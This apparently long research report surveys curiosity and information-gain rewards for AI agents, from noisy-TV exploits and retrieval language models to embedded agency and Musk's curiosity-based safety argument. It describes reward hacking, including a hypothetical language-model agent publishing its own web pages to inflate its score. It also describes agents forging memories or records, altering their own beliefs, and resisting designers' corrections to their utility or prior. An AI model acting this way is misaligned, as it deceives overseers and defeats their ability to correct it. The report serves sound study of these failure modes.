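Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on about 6.7 percent of its steps (±2.5 percentage points). It might have done better, but the mentor sometimes led it away from a dispenser, and its planner was slow to find the way back.

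The experiment shows that a mentor with no skill at finding rewards can still be very useful. But the conditions were ideal for Mentee, because the mentor knew every trap and never made a mistake. A human mentor in an unfamiliar world would know only some of the dangers.

### A mentor for a knowledge-seeker

Mentee's division of labor is hard to apply to a pure knowledge-seeker. Mentee leaves exploration to the mentor and pursues reward itself, but exploration is all a knowledge-seeker does, so if it left that to the mentor, it could only watch. Mentee's rule for asking the mentor would also suit it badly, because the agent asks less as it has less left to learn, which is when a knowledge-seeker becomes willing to run fatal experiments.

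A designer could instead limit the agent to actions that the mentor might take, and let it choose the one with the highest expected information gain. The agent would learn less and its safety would depend entirely on the mentor, but this would protect both the frogs and the agent's sensors if the mentor cared about them.

Since no mentor can be present all the time, the designer might instead use a program that predicts what the mentor would do, and penalize the agent for straying from the predictions. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) examines this method for reward-seeking agents, using a Kullback-Leibler divergence as the penalty. It argues that the penalty would struggle to stop an agent from obtaining near-maximal reward, though in many settings a safety measure should do at least that. One reason is that a good predictor still gives some probability to simple behaviors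 that the person would never choose. In an experiment with the language model Mixtral-8x7B as the predictor, a reward-seeking agent exploited this, which the paper calls "not catastrophic, but it is bad". A knowledge-seeker under the same kind of penalty could similarly carry out a simple but harmful experiment if the predictor gave it too high a probability.

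## Information gain as a training signal, 2016 to 2026

The information-seeking agent needs a set of hypotheses and an exact probability for each one. In AIXIjs the designer could supply both because the worlds were small mazes. A camera-equipped robot or a web-searching language model relies on a neural network, and its hypotheses are the possible settings of the network's weights. No computer can apply Bayes' rule exactly to all of them. Researchers therefore train agents on estimates of information gain, and an agent trained this way pursues a high estimate even when it isn't learning anything.

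### Beliefs about a network's weights

*VIME* simplifies the problem by keeping a separate belief about each weight in a network that predicts how a simulated machine will respond to an action. Each belief is a bell curve, with a mean for the best guess and a standard deviation for the uncertainty. After each step, the method calculates how far the new observation would move these curves. If the observation shifts one weight's mean by one standard deviation without changing the curve's width, the new belief diverges from the old by 0.72 bits. A shift half as large gives 0.18 bits. The estimated information gain is the sum of these divergences over all the weights.

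The agent receives the information gain in addition to a task reward. In one test, a simulated car received a reward only for escaping a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never succeeded in this task or in two similar ones, and agents with a bonus for prediction error also did badly. Agents with the information-gain bonus succeeded in most cases.

How such an agent explores depends on its method of estimating information gain as well as on what there is to learn. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced the agents' separate beliefs about each network weight with a better approximation, and the agents explored considerably more efficiently in all three tasks tested.

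The method rewards the agent for the divergence after each observation. In the earlier example with two test results, such one-step divergences added up to 1.268 bits when there was only 1 bit to learn, so an agent can collect more reward than there is information to gain.

*VIME* also divides each estimate by a typical recent value, so a typical step always counts for about 1, however little the agent is learning. By contrast, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a reward for information gain itself fades in the long run, as the agent's beliefs settle. *VIME*'s designers reasoned that once the network had learned everything, all steps would earn about the same bonus, so it would no longer favor any of them. But if the estimates still contain random errors, the division magnifies those errors too.

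### Curiosity as the only reward

Prediction error is easier to calculate than information gain. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games. An agent's reward was the squared difference between what its model predicted and what happened next. The training did not use the game's score or any signal that a game had ended.

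One version of the agent still scored more points than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Burda and colleagues suggest this works because game designers lead players toward new things as they progress. In Breakout, for example, hitting bricks scores points and leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. In a few games the curious agent did worse than random play.

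These agents treated death as "just another transition", worth avoiding only if it was boring. They did avoid it, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. This fits the theory, in which a knowledge-seeker values survival only for what it can still learn. The result doesn't show how a curious agent would respond to a permanent shutdown, because the games always restarted.

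Burda and colleagues built an environment to demonstrate the weakness of prediction error that Schmidhuber had identified in 1991. Their agents explored a nine-room maze and received a curiosity reward, plus a task reward for reaching the last room. The researchers then added a television and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal after long training. The researchers concluded that an agent that controls a source of randomness "can reward itself without making any actual progress".

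One attempted solution was to have the model predict only the features of the world that help reveal which action the agent took. Such a model can ignore a television that plays by itself, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that it fails once the agent has a remote control, because the random pictures then depend on the agent's actions.

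### Disagreement among several models

In the 2013 theory, an action is informative only if the hypotheses make different predictions about its outcome. This suggests a better solution, in which the agent compares the predictions of several networks. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta trained five networks on different samples of the agent's experience and rewarded the agent for actions on which the networks' predictions differed.

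For example, suppose a screen shows either 0 or 10, each half the time. Before training, the five networks might predict 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which gives a variance of 8. After enough training, they all predict the average, 5. The squared prediction error is still always 25, because 0 and 10 are both 5 away from the prediction, but the variance is zero, so the agent gets no reward for watching the screen.

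Pathak and colleagues confirmed this with images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by another 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for disagreement fell almost to zero in both cases, but the reward for prediction error stayed high after a 1.

Disagreement doesn't depend on what happens next, so the agent can calculate it before acting. This makes it closer to expected information gain than prediction error or the divergence after an observation is. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) trains an agent to explore by calculating disagreement in futures simulated with a learned model of the world.

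A test with a real robot arm also used disagreement as the only reward. After 700 practice interactions, the arm touched objects it had never encountered in about 67 percent of its attempts. An arm that moved at random did so in 17 percent of attempts, and an arm trained on prediction error did so in 1 percent.

However, five networks are a poor substitute for a full set of hypotheses. If they all make the same wrong prediction, the agent has no incentive to investigate. The ideal agent avoids this problem because its hypotheses include the true environment, which keeps some weight and still yields different predictions from the others.

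### Learning progress in noisy worlds

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to another of Schmidhuber's ideas, rewarding improvement in prediction. In their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, one network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates what the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is that estimate minus the first network's current error, both on a logarithmic scale. As in Schmidhuber's system, an agent gets almost no reward on average from watching noise.

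Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the inequality sets only a lower limit on the reward, which doesn't rule out a large reward for a small gain.

They tested the method on a car in a valley, with a few task rewards hidden at random places. In one version, the agent could also take an action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. This action resembles a delusion box that produces noise. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited.

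| Curiosity signal | Regions visited without the noise action | Regions visited with it | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on features tied to the agent's actions | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

The first agent's collapse suggests that it spent most of its time producing noise. The disagreement agent also lost a third of its coverage, probably because its networks need many examples before they agree about noise, and until then the agent treats noise as something to learn. The learning-progress agent held up best, but its lead over the disagreement agent in the noisy version is small compared with the variation among its five runs. It also explored less when there was no noise.

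In a 3D maze where curiosity was the only reward, agents rewarded for learning progress reached the most places in both noisy versions. Without noise, agents rewarded for unfamiliar views reached slightly more.

### Language models that search for answers

Researchers have recently begun using information gain to train language models to look things up. In a forerunner of this work, *Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (2016), Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler trained networks to answer questions about a picture, such as whether a person was wearing a hat, while seeing only a few small blocks of it. They rewarded a network for the task itself and also for each block request that improved its guess about the whole picture.

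*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a model that answers questions using a search engine. The usual reward for a correct final answer doesn't show which searches helped, so the method also rewards each search for the information it provides.

Their definitions follow the standard theory, except that the unknown is the answer to a question rather than the true environment. The realized gain of a search is how much it lowers the model's uncertainty about the answer, and the expected gain is the average of this reduction over the results the search might return.

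A language model doesn't store a list of answers with probabilities, so Hu and colleagues estimate its beliefs in four steps:

1. The model answers the question 12 times without the retrieved documents and 12 times with them.
2. A second language model checks whether each pair of answers implies each other. "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count as the same answer.
3. The probabilities of all the wordings of an answer are added together.
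4. The entropy of the resulting distribution serves as the measure of uncertainty.

A serious flaw of this measure is that entropy falls whenever the model becomes more confident, even in a wrong answer. During training, Hu and colleagues therefore reward the change in the log probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. This resembles Bernardo's way of scoring beliefs. The table compares the two measures for a question with one right and one wrong answer.

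| Retrieved document | Belief in the right answer | Drop in entropy (bits) | Change in log probability of the right answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.848 |
| False but convincing | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.531 | −2.322 |
| Confusing | 0.9 → 0.5 | −0.531 | −0.848 |

The false document scores as high as the helpful one on the entropy measure. A source that leaves the model less certain gets a negative gain, but a source that completely convinces it of something false gets a positive one.

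The full reward is 1 for a correct final answer plus λ (lambda) times the average information gain per search, so the gain is added to a task reward. The researchers trained a model with 3 billion weights and tested it on seven sets of questions. On average, it answered 29.9 percent correctly without the bonus and 34.6 percent with λ at 0.6.

The results for other values were 32.7 percent at 0.2, 31.5 at 0.4, 30.4 at 0.8 and 32.0 at 1.0. Hu and colleagues conclude that too much emphasis on information gain harms performance. Every value did better than no bonus, but the results vary so irregularly that chance may explain some of the differences.

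The bonus also made searching more efficient. On one set of questions that require combining several facts, a larger version of the model (7 billion weights) answered 41.4 percent correctly with at most two searches. A comparison model of the same size, trained without the bonus, never got above 34.6 percent, even with eight searches.

Two of their examples show how the reward works for single searches. In one, the model was asked who plays the hitman in *The Hitman's Bodyguard*. It found documents naming the right actor but gave a wrong answer, and the search still earned a gain of 0.808. In the other, the model was asked whether *Instinct* and *Popular Mechanics* are both magazines. The search engine returned a page about a song called "Instinct", and the model concluded that *Instinct* wasn't a magazine. That search received a gain of −0.915, which means the model's probability for the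 right answer fell by about 60 percent if the logarithm is natural.

Hu and colleagues consider such negative gains useful because they discourage the model from making searches that mislead it. They say the song raised the model's uncertainty, but the score shows only that the model gave less probability to the correct answer. It may well have become more certain of the wrong one. An exact Bayesian agent can also have a negative gain from a single observation, as in the earlier example where tails followed heads, but the average gain it expects beforehand is never negative. A language model that believes whatever it reads has no such guarantee.

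*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards an agent for each turn of a conversation, based on the change in the log probability it assigns to the correct answer. But training changes these probabilities as well as the agent's behavior, so the same turn may earn a different reward later in training. *CIGPO* (2026) avoids this by measuring the change with a copy of the model that stays fixed throughout training. It adds this reward to a score for the final answer.

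All of these rewards depend on an answer the designers already have. The model learns to find out what they want it to, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent would investigate whatever it was most uncertain about.

### Choosing scientific questions

Scientific discovery is closer to the original idea, because nobody knows the answers in advance. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system that searches for hypotheses whose test results surprise a language model. The system samples the model's judgments of a hypothesis before and after giving it the evidence, and measures how much they change. This change is the only reward for the search, which is the same kind of tree search that AIXIjs uses. In a study with human participants, two-thirds of the discoveries that surprised the model also surprised the participants.

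However, Agarwal, Adamson and McCallum (2026) found in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* that the system earned "spurious rewards" because the language model's initial beliefs stayed the same throughout the search, whatever the earlier results. Suppose the system finds that a fertilizer unexpectedly slows the growth of wheat, then finds the same effect in barley. A scientist would find the second result less surprising than the first, but the system would score both as equally surprising. It could therefore keep collecting reward for variations on the same discovery.

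Agarwal and colleagues corrected this by giving the model the evidence from earlier tests before asking for its opinion, and by changing the search to favor more varied hypotheses. Across five fields, total surprise measured this way was on average 30.62 percent higher than with the original search. The new search is therefore better at finding results that surprise an informed model, but because the measure is still the model's surprise, the increase doesn't directly show that the discoveries are more important or more often true.

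The method in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the 2013 agent. A language model proposes types of equations that might describe an unknown system. A separate program fits the equations to the data, weights each one by the evidence for it, and averages their predictions, much like the mixture in the theory. The method then chooses experiments that distinguish between the candidate equations. The task is to identify the right equation, so learning doesn't compete with another reward.

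On four sets of scientific problems, the system predicted results more accurately than language models without the separate program, and it found the exact form of the equation more often. The theory assumes that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses from the start. The system partly relaxes this assumption because its language model can propose new candidates, though the model must still propose the right one at some point.

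### When the score rises without learning

Orseau argued that an agent can't fake knowledge because it already knows any information it planted itself. This holds for an agent that uses the same exact beliefs to choose its actions and measure its learning. In most of the trained systems, one network chooses the actions and another measures the learning. The first network can learn to keep pressing a button that shows random pictures, because the second never learns to predict them and so keeps producing reward. The training doesn't make the agent discount rewards it produced itself.

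Better estimates would help, but Elmoznino and colleagues show that several curiosity rewards calculated from prediction errors cannot, in general, identify the true information gain within a finite number of steps. Their result concerns models that learn from the data in their input without changing their weights. The problem becomes manageable in the setting Lindley studied, where a scientist chooses experiments to learn about a fixed unknown. This favors systems that choose separate experiments over agents that move through a world and change it as they go.

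An agent can exploit even a perfect estimate of information gain if the estimate measures the wrong kind of information. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent rewarded for learning about the current state of the world. Each throw of a fair die gives this agent 2.58 bits of information about which face is up, so it can keep earning reward by throwing the die forever. The paper calls this "camping on a toy". The 2013 agent would have no reason to keep throwing once it knew the die was fair, because it values only information about which hypothesis is true.

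The spurious rewards that Agarwal and colleagues found show that a search can score highly on estimated information gain while learning less than its score implies. The noise experiments show the same problem for prediction error and, to a lesser extent, for disagreement. None of these works reports an agent that tampered with its reward calculation or the record of its beliefs. But the agents had no obvious way to do so, because the researchers' software calculated the rewards. The lack of such cases is therefore weak evidence of what a more capable agent with wider access would do.

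A language-model agent that could publish web pages could earn reward more simply. Suppose it writes a page that confidently gives one answer to an open question, and later finds the page in a search. If the model used to measure the agent's beliefs has no record of who wrote the page, its confidence in that answer may rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and the agent will earn 0.531 bits under the entropy measure. An ideal knowledge-seeker would gain nothing, because it would remember writing the page. Tying the reward to the correct answer would prevent this, but the designers don't have the correct answer to an open question.

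## Agents that can change how they learn

The ideal knowledge-seeker gains nothing from rereading a web page it wrote, because it remembers writing the page. In the standard model, nothing in the world can alter the agent's history or the beliefs that Bayes' rule derives from that history. But a real machine keeps its history in memory chips and its updating rule in a program, and the machine or anything else with access to them could change both.

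### Moving the agent into its world

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the problem, compares two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his mind every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She is made of the same parts as the rest of it, so it can damage her and she can alter herself. She is also smaller than the world, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. AIXI and the knowledge-seeking agents of 2011 and 2013 are like Alexei.

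There are many cases in between. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) starts from AIXI, describes a range of agents that are partly inside their worlds, and identifies ways they could wirehead. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the standard model is quite safe to use as long as nothing can break, age or drug the agent's brain, and that a program is even easier to tamper with than a brain.

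In a companion to their 2011 work on the delusion box, Orseau and Ring let an agent rewrite its own program, while the world could read the program but not change it. They note that this made the agent mortal in a sense, because it could turn itself into something that no longer pursued its goal. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment in which such an agent is offered a higher reward than it could get in any other way, but only if it makes itself unable to do anything except repeat one default action. An agent that maximizes its reward should accept if the offer is genuine.

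For a knowledge-seeker, the offer would have to consist of information. Suppose the agent could learn 8 bits through its own experiments, or become a simpleton in front of a screen that displays 10 bits of new facts. If it is sure the screen will display them, it accepts. If it thinks there is an even chance that the screen will stay blank, it expects 5 bits from the facts and 1 bit from learning whether the offer was genuine, so it refuses because the total is only 6 bits. But the simpleton doesn't calculate anything, so it can't learn from the screen. The 10 bits count only if the score depends on what the agent observes, even when no program inside it draws conclusions from those observations.

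Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, take this separation of score and agent to its limit. They first move the agent's program and memory into the world, where the world can overwrite them, but leave an outside device to run the program. Then they remove the device too, so that the world itself computes the agent. All that remains of the agent is a block of memory whose contents change over time. If s is the block's next state, the value of the history so far is

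V(history) = Σ over s of ρ(s | history) · [ γ · u(history, s) + V(history, s) ]

where ρ gives the probability of each next state, u is the score and γ (gamma) is the weight of that step. Unlike the earlier formulas for planning, this one contains no maximum over actions, because once the program is running, everything it does is part of what the world does. The only choice left is the designers' choice of the initial program, out of all programs up to a given length.

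Orseau and Ring point out that the chosen program doesn't have to contain the score in any form. They imagine a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, with a score of 1 for as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. The best program is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, whether or not any part of the program represents hearts. If the score were information gain, the best program might be one that kept passing unread books in front of a camera, even if it had no beliefs.

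In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) agree that this model seems to capture all the problems of an agent inside its world, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. Orseau had already answered a similar complaint in his interview with Muehlhauser: "don't blame the framework, blame the real world". Both points are fair, because the model defines exactly what designers would want to solve for but gives them almost no help in solving it.

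### Which beliefs do the scoring

The formula for the information-seeking agent's value contains w(ν | h), the agent's current beliefs. In theory, Bayes' rule derives these from the starting prior and the history, so there is only one way to measure the information gained. In a machine that can alter its memory, the stored beliefs may differ from those Bayes' rule would give, and the measurement then depends on which of the two the designer uses in the formula.

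In an example invented for this report, a card is equally likely to be red or black. The agent looks at it, sees red and gains 1 bit. It then deletes its record of the look, resets its stored belief to even odds, and looks again. If the reward for each observation is the amount by which it reduces the entropy of the agent's stored beliefs, the second look earns another bit, and so does every later look that follows a reset.

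Suppose forgetting the card and looking at it again takes two steps and yields 1 bit, while answering a new question takes three steps and also yields 1 bit. Over 12 steps, the agent would gain 6 bits from the card or 4 bits from new questions, so it chooses the card. The entropy of the prior no longer limits the total information it can gain, because the agent keeps restoring the uncertainty it has removed.

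The second look provides no information when measured by the starting prior and everything that has really happened, because every hypothesis consistent with the first look already predicts red. The total stays at 1 bit after any number of cycles.

A designer might try to fix the momentary score by subtracting what the agent forgets. This works if the score counts every change in entropy, because resetting the belief subtracts 1 bit, which cancels the next gain. It fails if the score is the divergence of the agent's new beliefs from its old ones. The divergence of even odds from a 99 percent belief in red is 2.33 bits, so the agent would score more by forgetting the card than by looking at it.

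Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied a closely related choice. Their agents can replace their own policy or utility function at any step. The researchers compared three ways in which an agent might judge a plan:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that time.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will choose all its future actions.
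- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and takes into account how its modified self will act.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a faulty text interface. One command would change its utility function to one that always returns 1. The researchers prove that giving this command at every step is optimal for a hedonistic agent, since no plan can score more than 1 per step. An ignorant agent is indifferent to all modifications, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent foresees that it would play worse chess afterward, so it doesn't give the command. Their third theorem is that a realistic agent will go on acting as well as possible by its original standard, whatever policies it switches to. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

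Everitt and colleagues say their framework covers the 2011 knowledge-seeker, whose utility is 1 − ρ(h). A realistic version of that agent therefore has no reason to replace its goal with an easier one. The agent with the card keeps its goal but is hedonistic about its beliefs, because it counts the bits that its later self will record. A realistic agent that has seen red expects to see red again, so it assigns no value to forgetting the card and looking again.

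The theorem doesn't directly cover this case, because it assumes that the agent's forecasts don't depend on any modification. One could treat altered beliefs as another change of policy if they affected the world only through the actions they lead to. This condition fails if the agent reads its own memory as it reads any other part of the world, because altering the memory then changes what the agent will observe.

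The theorem also assumes perfect rationality. A machine that can only estimate values might accept a change that reduces how much it can learn by 1 percent. After 100 such changes, it could learn only 37 percent as much as it could at the start.

### Wider priors, false memories and faulty rules

An agent could alter its beliefs in other ways to raise a momentary score. It could widen its prior, for example by deciding that the card is equally likely to be any of 16 colors. Seeing red would then give it 4 bits instead of 1, or 10 bits with 1,024 colors. It could plant a false memory, such as hearing from a witness who is right nine times in ten that the card is red. Or it could adopt an updating rule that makes it 99 percent sure of red when a clock ticks.

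The table applies four scores to these alterations, again in a made-up example. The momentary score counts the drop in entropy at each real or apparent observation. The net score counts every change in the entropy of the stored beliefs. The history score is the information that the true history provides, measured by the starting prior. The final-belief score measures how much closer to the truth the agent's stored beliefs are at the end than at the start. It is the expected rise in the logarithm of the probability they give to the true color, calculated using the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives after the true history. All figures are in bits.

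| What the agent does | Momentary score | Net score | History score | Final-belief score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Looks, forgets, looks again | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Looks, then forgets for good | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Widens its prior to 16 colors, then looks | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plants the false memory and doesn't look | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | −0.737 |
| Installs the faulty rule and doesn't look | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0 | −2.329 |

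The momentary score rewards all of these tricks. The net score doesn't reward forgetting or widening, since both raise entropy before the next look lowers it, but it does reward anything that makes the agent more confident, with or without evidence. The history score rewards none of them.

However, an agent with the history score also has no reason to keep what it has learned, except to help it choose later experiments, so it may end up knowing very little even after collecting informative experiences. It gets full credit for a card it has looked at and forgotten. If an accident erases the answer but leaves a note that the agent has already looked, the agent gains nothing by looking again.

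The final-belief score corrects this. It is Bernardo's way of scoring a report, with the machine's memory as the report. Let w be the starting beliefs, p the beliefs that Bayes' rule would derive from the true history, and q the beliefs the machine actually holds at the end. The score is then

KL(p ‖ w) − KL(p ‖ q)

The first term is the history score. The second is zero when the machine believes exactly what it should and positive otherwise, so any alteration that leaves its final beliefs wrong lowers the score. An agent whose beliefs are still intact can use them to predict this loss and would reject the false memory and the faulty rule.

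This score depends on the agent's internal state. Everitt and colleagues assume utility functions that don't depend on modifications, so their theorem doesn't apply to this score. No work cited here proves that an agent with this score would not tamper with its beliefs.

The history and final-belief scores both depend on an accurate record of what happened. If a machine applies the starting prior to whatever its memory contains, it can raise its score by writing something improbable there. With a utility of 1 − ρ(h), for example, a fabricated record with a prior weight of 2^(−40) would score almost the maximum of 1. The ideal agent would account for its own forgery, but a separate program that only reads the memory would not.

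Keeping the starting prior fixed creates another problem when that prior is wrong. Suppose the card is green and the prior allows only red and black. The agent gave green a probability of zero, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. Adding green to the hypotheses would be an improvement, but neither score would count it because both treat green as impossible. An ideal agent that considers every computable world has little need for such repairs. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent inside its world does need them, because the true world is too large to be among its hypotheses and the agent will have to update in ways that Bayes' rule doesn't allow.

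The agent may also resist when others try to make the repair. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will oppose designers who want to correct a badly chosen utility function. A knowledge-seeker's prior is part of its utility function, so it could oppose a better prior for the same reason. It is easier to work with than a reward-seeker in one respect, because it has no reason to stop exploring. Methods that force a reward-seeker to explore typically lower its expected reward, so a realistic one may remove them from its program.

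### When the world rewrites the memory

Even if an agent would never falsify its own memory, something else still could. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring leave the agent's program alone but let the world rewrite the agent's memory at every step. The agent doesn't know this can happen.

Sometimes an ideal agent could prove that a record is false. It could check whether it would have taken each recorded action, given the observations listed before it. If it would not have taken one of them, someone has changed the record.

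The world can easily defeat this check by shortening the record. Suppose the agent acts normally for ten steps, and the world then deletes the last five, changes the last remaining observation, and repeats the process. Every action in the record is still one the agent would have taken, but the agent keeps losing half its experience. Orseau and Ring prove that the number of undetected changes can grow in proportion to time.

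With a reliable clock, the agent could detect the missing steps, so the world would have to construct a complete false past of the right length, including the actions the agent would have taken in it. According to Orseau and Ring, the world can keep doing this indefinitely to a prediction-seeking or reward-seeking agent, because such agents eventually settle into behavior that a program can predict. A world could alternate forever between giving the agent a past in which it always saw 0 and one in which it always saw 1.

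They argue that a world can do this to the 2011 knowledge-seeker only a finite number of times. Suppose a program could predict the agent's every action. Then there would be a second world that responded like the true one to every predicted action, but differently to some action the agent never took. The agent would never find out which world it was in. But Orseau had proved that it eventually does, so no program can predict all its actions.

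The result is promising, but Orseau and Ring present it as an argument rather than a proof, and they note a gap. A simple substitution, such as exchanging all the 0s and 1s, might turn a true record into a false one without any prediction. They rule out that exchange because the agent's first action is always the same, but they don't rule out all other substitutions. The argument also relies on a convergence proof that assumes a deterministic world and an agent with an intact memory. Even if the argument holds, a single change could replace everything the agent knew, and detecting the forgery wouldn't restore the original record.

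Orseau and Ring prove that unreliable memory can make random behavior necessary. In their example, the world keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state and gives a reward only if the agent departs from an action it took earlier. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same state, so it never gets the reward. An agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin gets it half the time. Randomness would also help a knowledge-seeker that has two sealed boxes and a memory that is wiped at every step. A deterministic agent would open the same box forever, while a random one would eventually open both. It would get credit for both boxes under the history score, but none under the final-belief score once the world had wiped its memory again.

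An agent that knew about the problem could treat its memory as evidence and infer which worlds would have produced it. To do this, it would have to assign a probability to each possible memory without knowing how much time had passed or what it had done before. Orseau and Ring propose a formula that gives equal weight to all action sequences of the same length, but they suspect that no perfect method exists.

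### Agents that don't know what they will do

An agent that is part of the world may have beliefs about its own next action, as it does about other facts about the world. Demski and Garrabrant show how such beliefs can cause problems. Suppose an agent is certain that it won't open a box. To calculate what it would expect to see inside, it has to divide by the probability that it opens the box, which is zero, so it can't estimate how much information it is missing.

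Wyeth and Hutter study "joint AIXI", a direct way of putting AIXI inside its world that uses one universal mixture to predict the whole sequence of actions and observations. They test it on a world that repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably sure that the next observation will match its last action, and the probability it gives to the whole series of observations falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI keeps that probability above a fixed positive value.

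The failure may never occur in practice, because the sequences that cause it are uncomputable and Wyeth and Hutter chose them to be as unhelpful as possible. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever act that way. They also prove that rescaling the mixture's probabilities to add up to 1 lets the agent learn every deterministic world in which the observations never stop. Whether this result extends to worlds that involve chance is an open question.

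The proof of the 2013 theorem about actions the agent doesn't take requires the true environment to keep some weight whatever the agent does. In joint AIXI, the agent's own actions also change the weights of its hypotheses, so a designer couldn't assume that the true environment would keep any.

Other designs avoid the difficulty by making the agent's behavior something that its own hypotheses can describe. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues) defines Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to agents with beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the truth. To ensure that the hypotheses include the true universe,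 the paper uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that can answer questions about programs that themselves consult it. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, and note that an ordinary program can produce estimates that converge to such an oracle's answers. Their main reservation is that these agents still have unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how they would handle improving themselves.

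A knowledge-seeking agent that was uncertain about its own future actions would gain information just by acting. Suppose an agent is about to make ten left or right turns, and it considers all 1,024 sequences equally likely, each belonging to a different possible universe. Every turn rules out half of the remaining universes, so the agent gains 10 bits by walking at random, even if it learns nothing about its surroundings. Orseau's argument that an agent can't fake knowledge assumes that the agent already knows what it will introduce into the world, but this agent doesn't know which turns it will make.

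A designer could count only information about the surroundings, but this is hard to separate from information about the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues stress that in their model, an agent's own actions are evidence about everything else, including other agents that resemble it. If a second machine runs the same program in the next room, the walker learns from its own turns which way the other will go. A score that left out everything the agent learned from its own behavior would miss this information about its surroundings. No work cited here defines an information-seeking agent for this setting or proves a version of the 2013 theorem for one.

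## Would a curious AI protect what it studies? The argument from 2023 to 2026

The theory of knowledge-seeking agents does not imply that such an agent would protect what it studies. Elon Musk nevertheless made this idea the safety plan of xAI, the AI company he launched in July 2023. He argued that curiosity alone would keep an AI from causing human extinction, because an AI that wanted above all to understand the universe would find people interesting and keep them alive.

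### Musk's case

Musk described the plan a few months before the launch, when he still called the future system TruthGPT. According to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, he said that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe". At the launch, he compared people with the rest of the solar system and said that to a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). According to a transcript on Readwise, he added that he loves Mars but finds it much less interesting than an Earth with people on it.

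Elon Musk preferred curiosity to a built-in moral code for two reasons. NBC San Diego reported his worry that someone would have to decide whose morality to program. He also feared that an AI trained to be good could turn into the opposite, which he called the Waluigi problem, after the evil counterpart of the video game character Luigi. Dezeen reported him saying that trying to understand the universe was "the best thing that I can come up with" for AI safety, though he didn't claim to have a proof.

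In July 2025, Hetzner reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that Musk thought AI would "most likely" be good for mankind. Musk defended his plan at greater length in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said people would not stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than themselves, so its values would have to protect them. He argued that an AI whose mission was to understand would want intelligence to spread and last, because understanding requires a mind. It would also be curious about where humanity was heading, and could find out only if humanity continued.

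Musk also argued that killing everyone would free enough material for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all much like the existing ones, while the AI would lose whatever it could have learned from people. He said that all this was a matter of probabilities and that the AI might not keep to its mission.

Musk repeated the main claim in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), saying that a curious and "maximally truth-seeking" AI would foster humanity. In October 2026 he told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that a curious AI would see human civilization as a valuable sample to study. In Huxiu's Chinese translation of that conversation, *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he also compares humanity's future to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whose keepers mark the boundary and mostly leave them alone.

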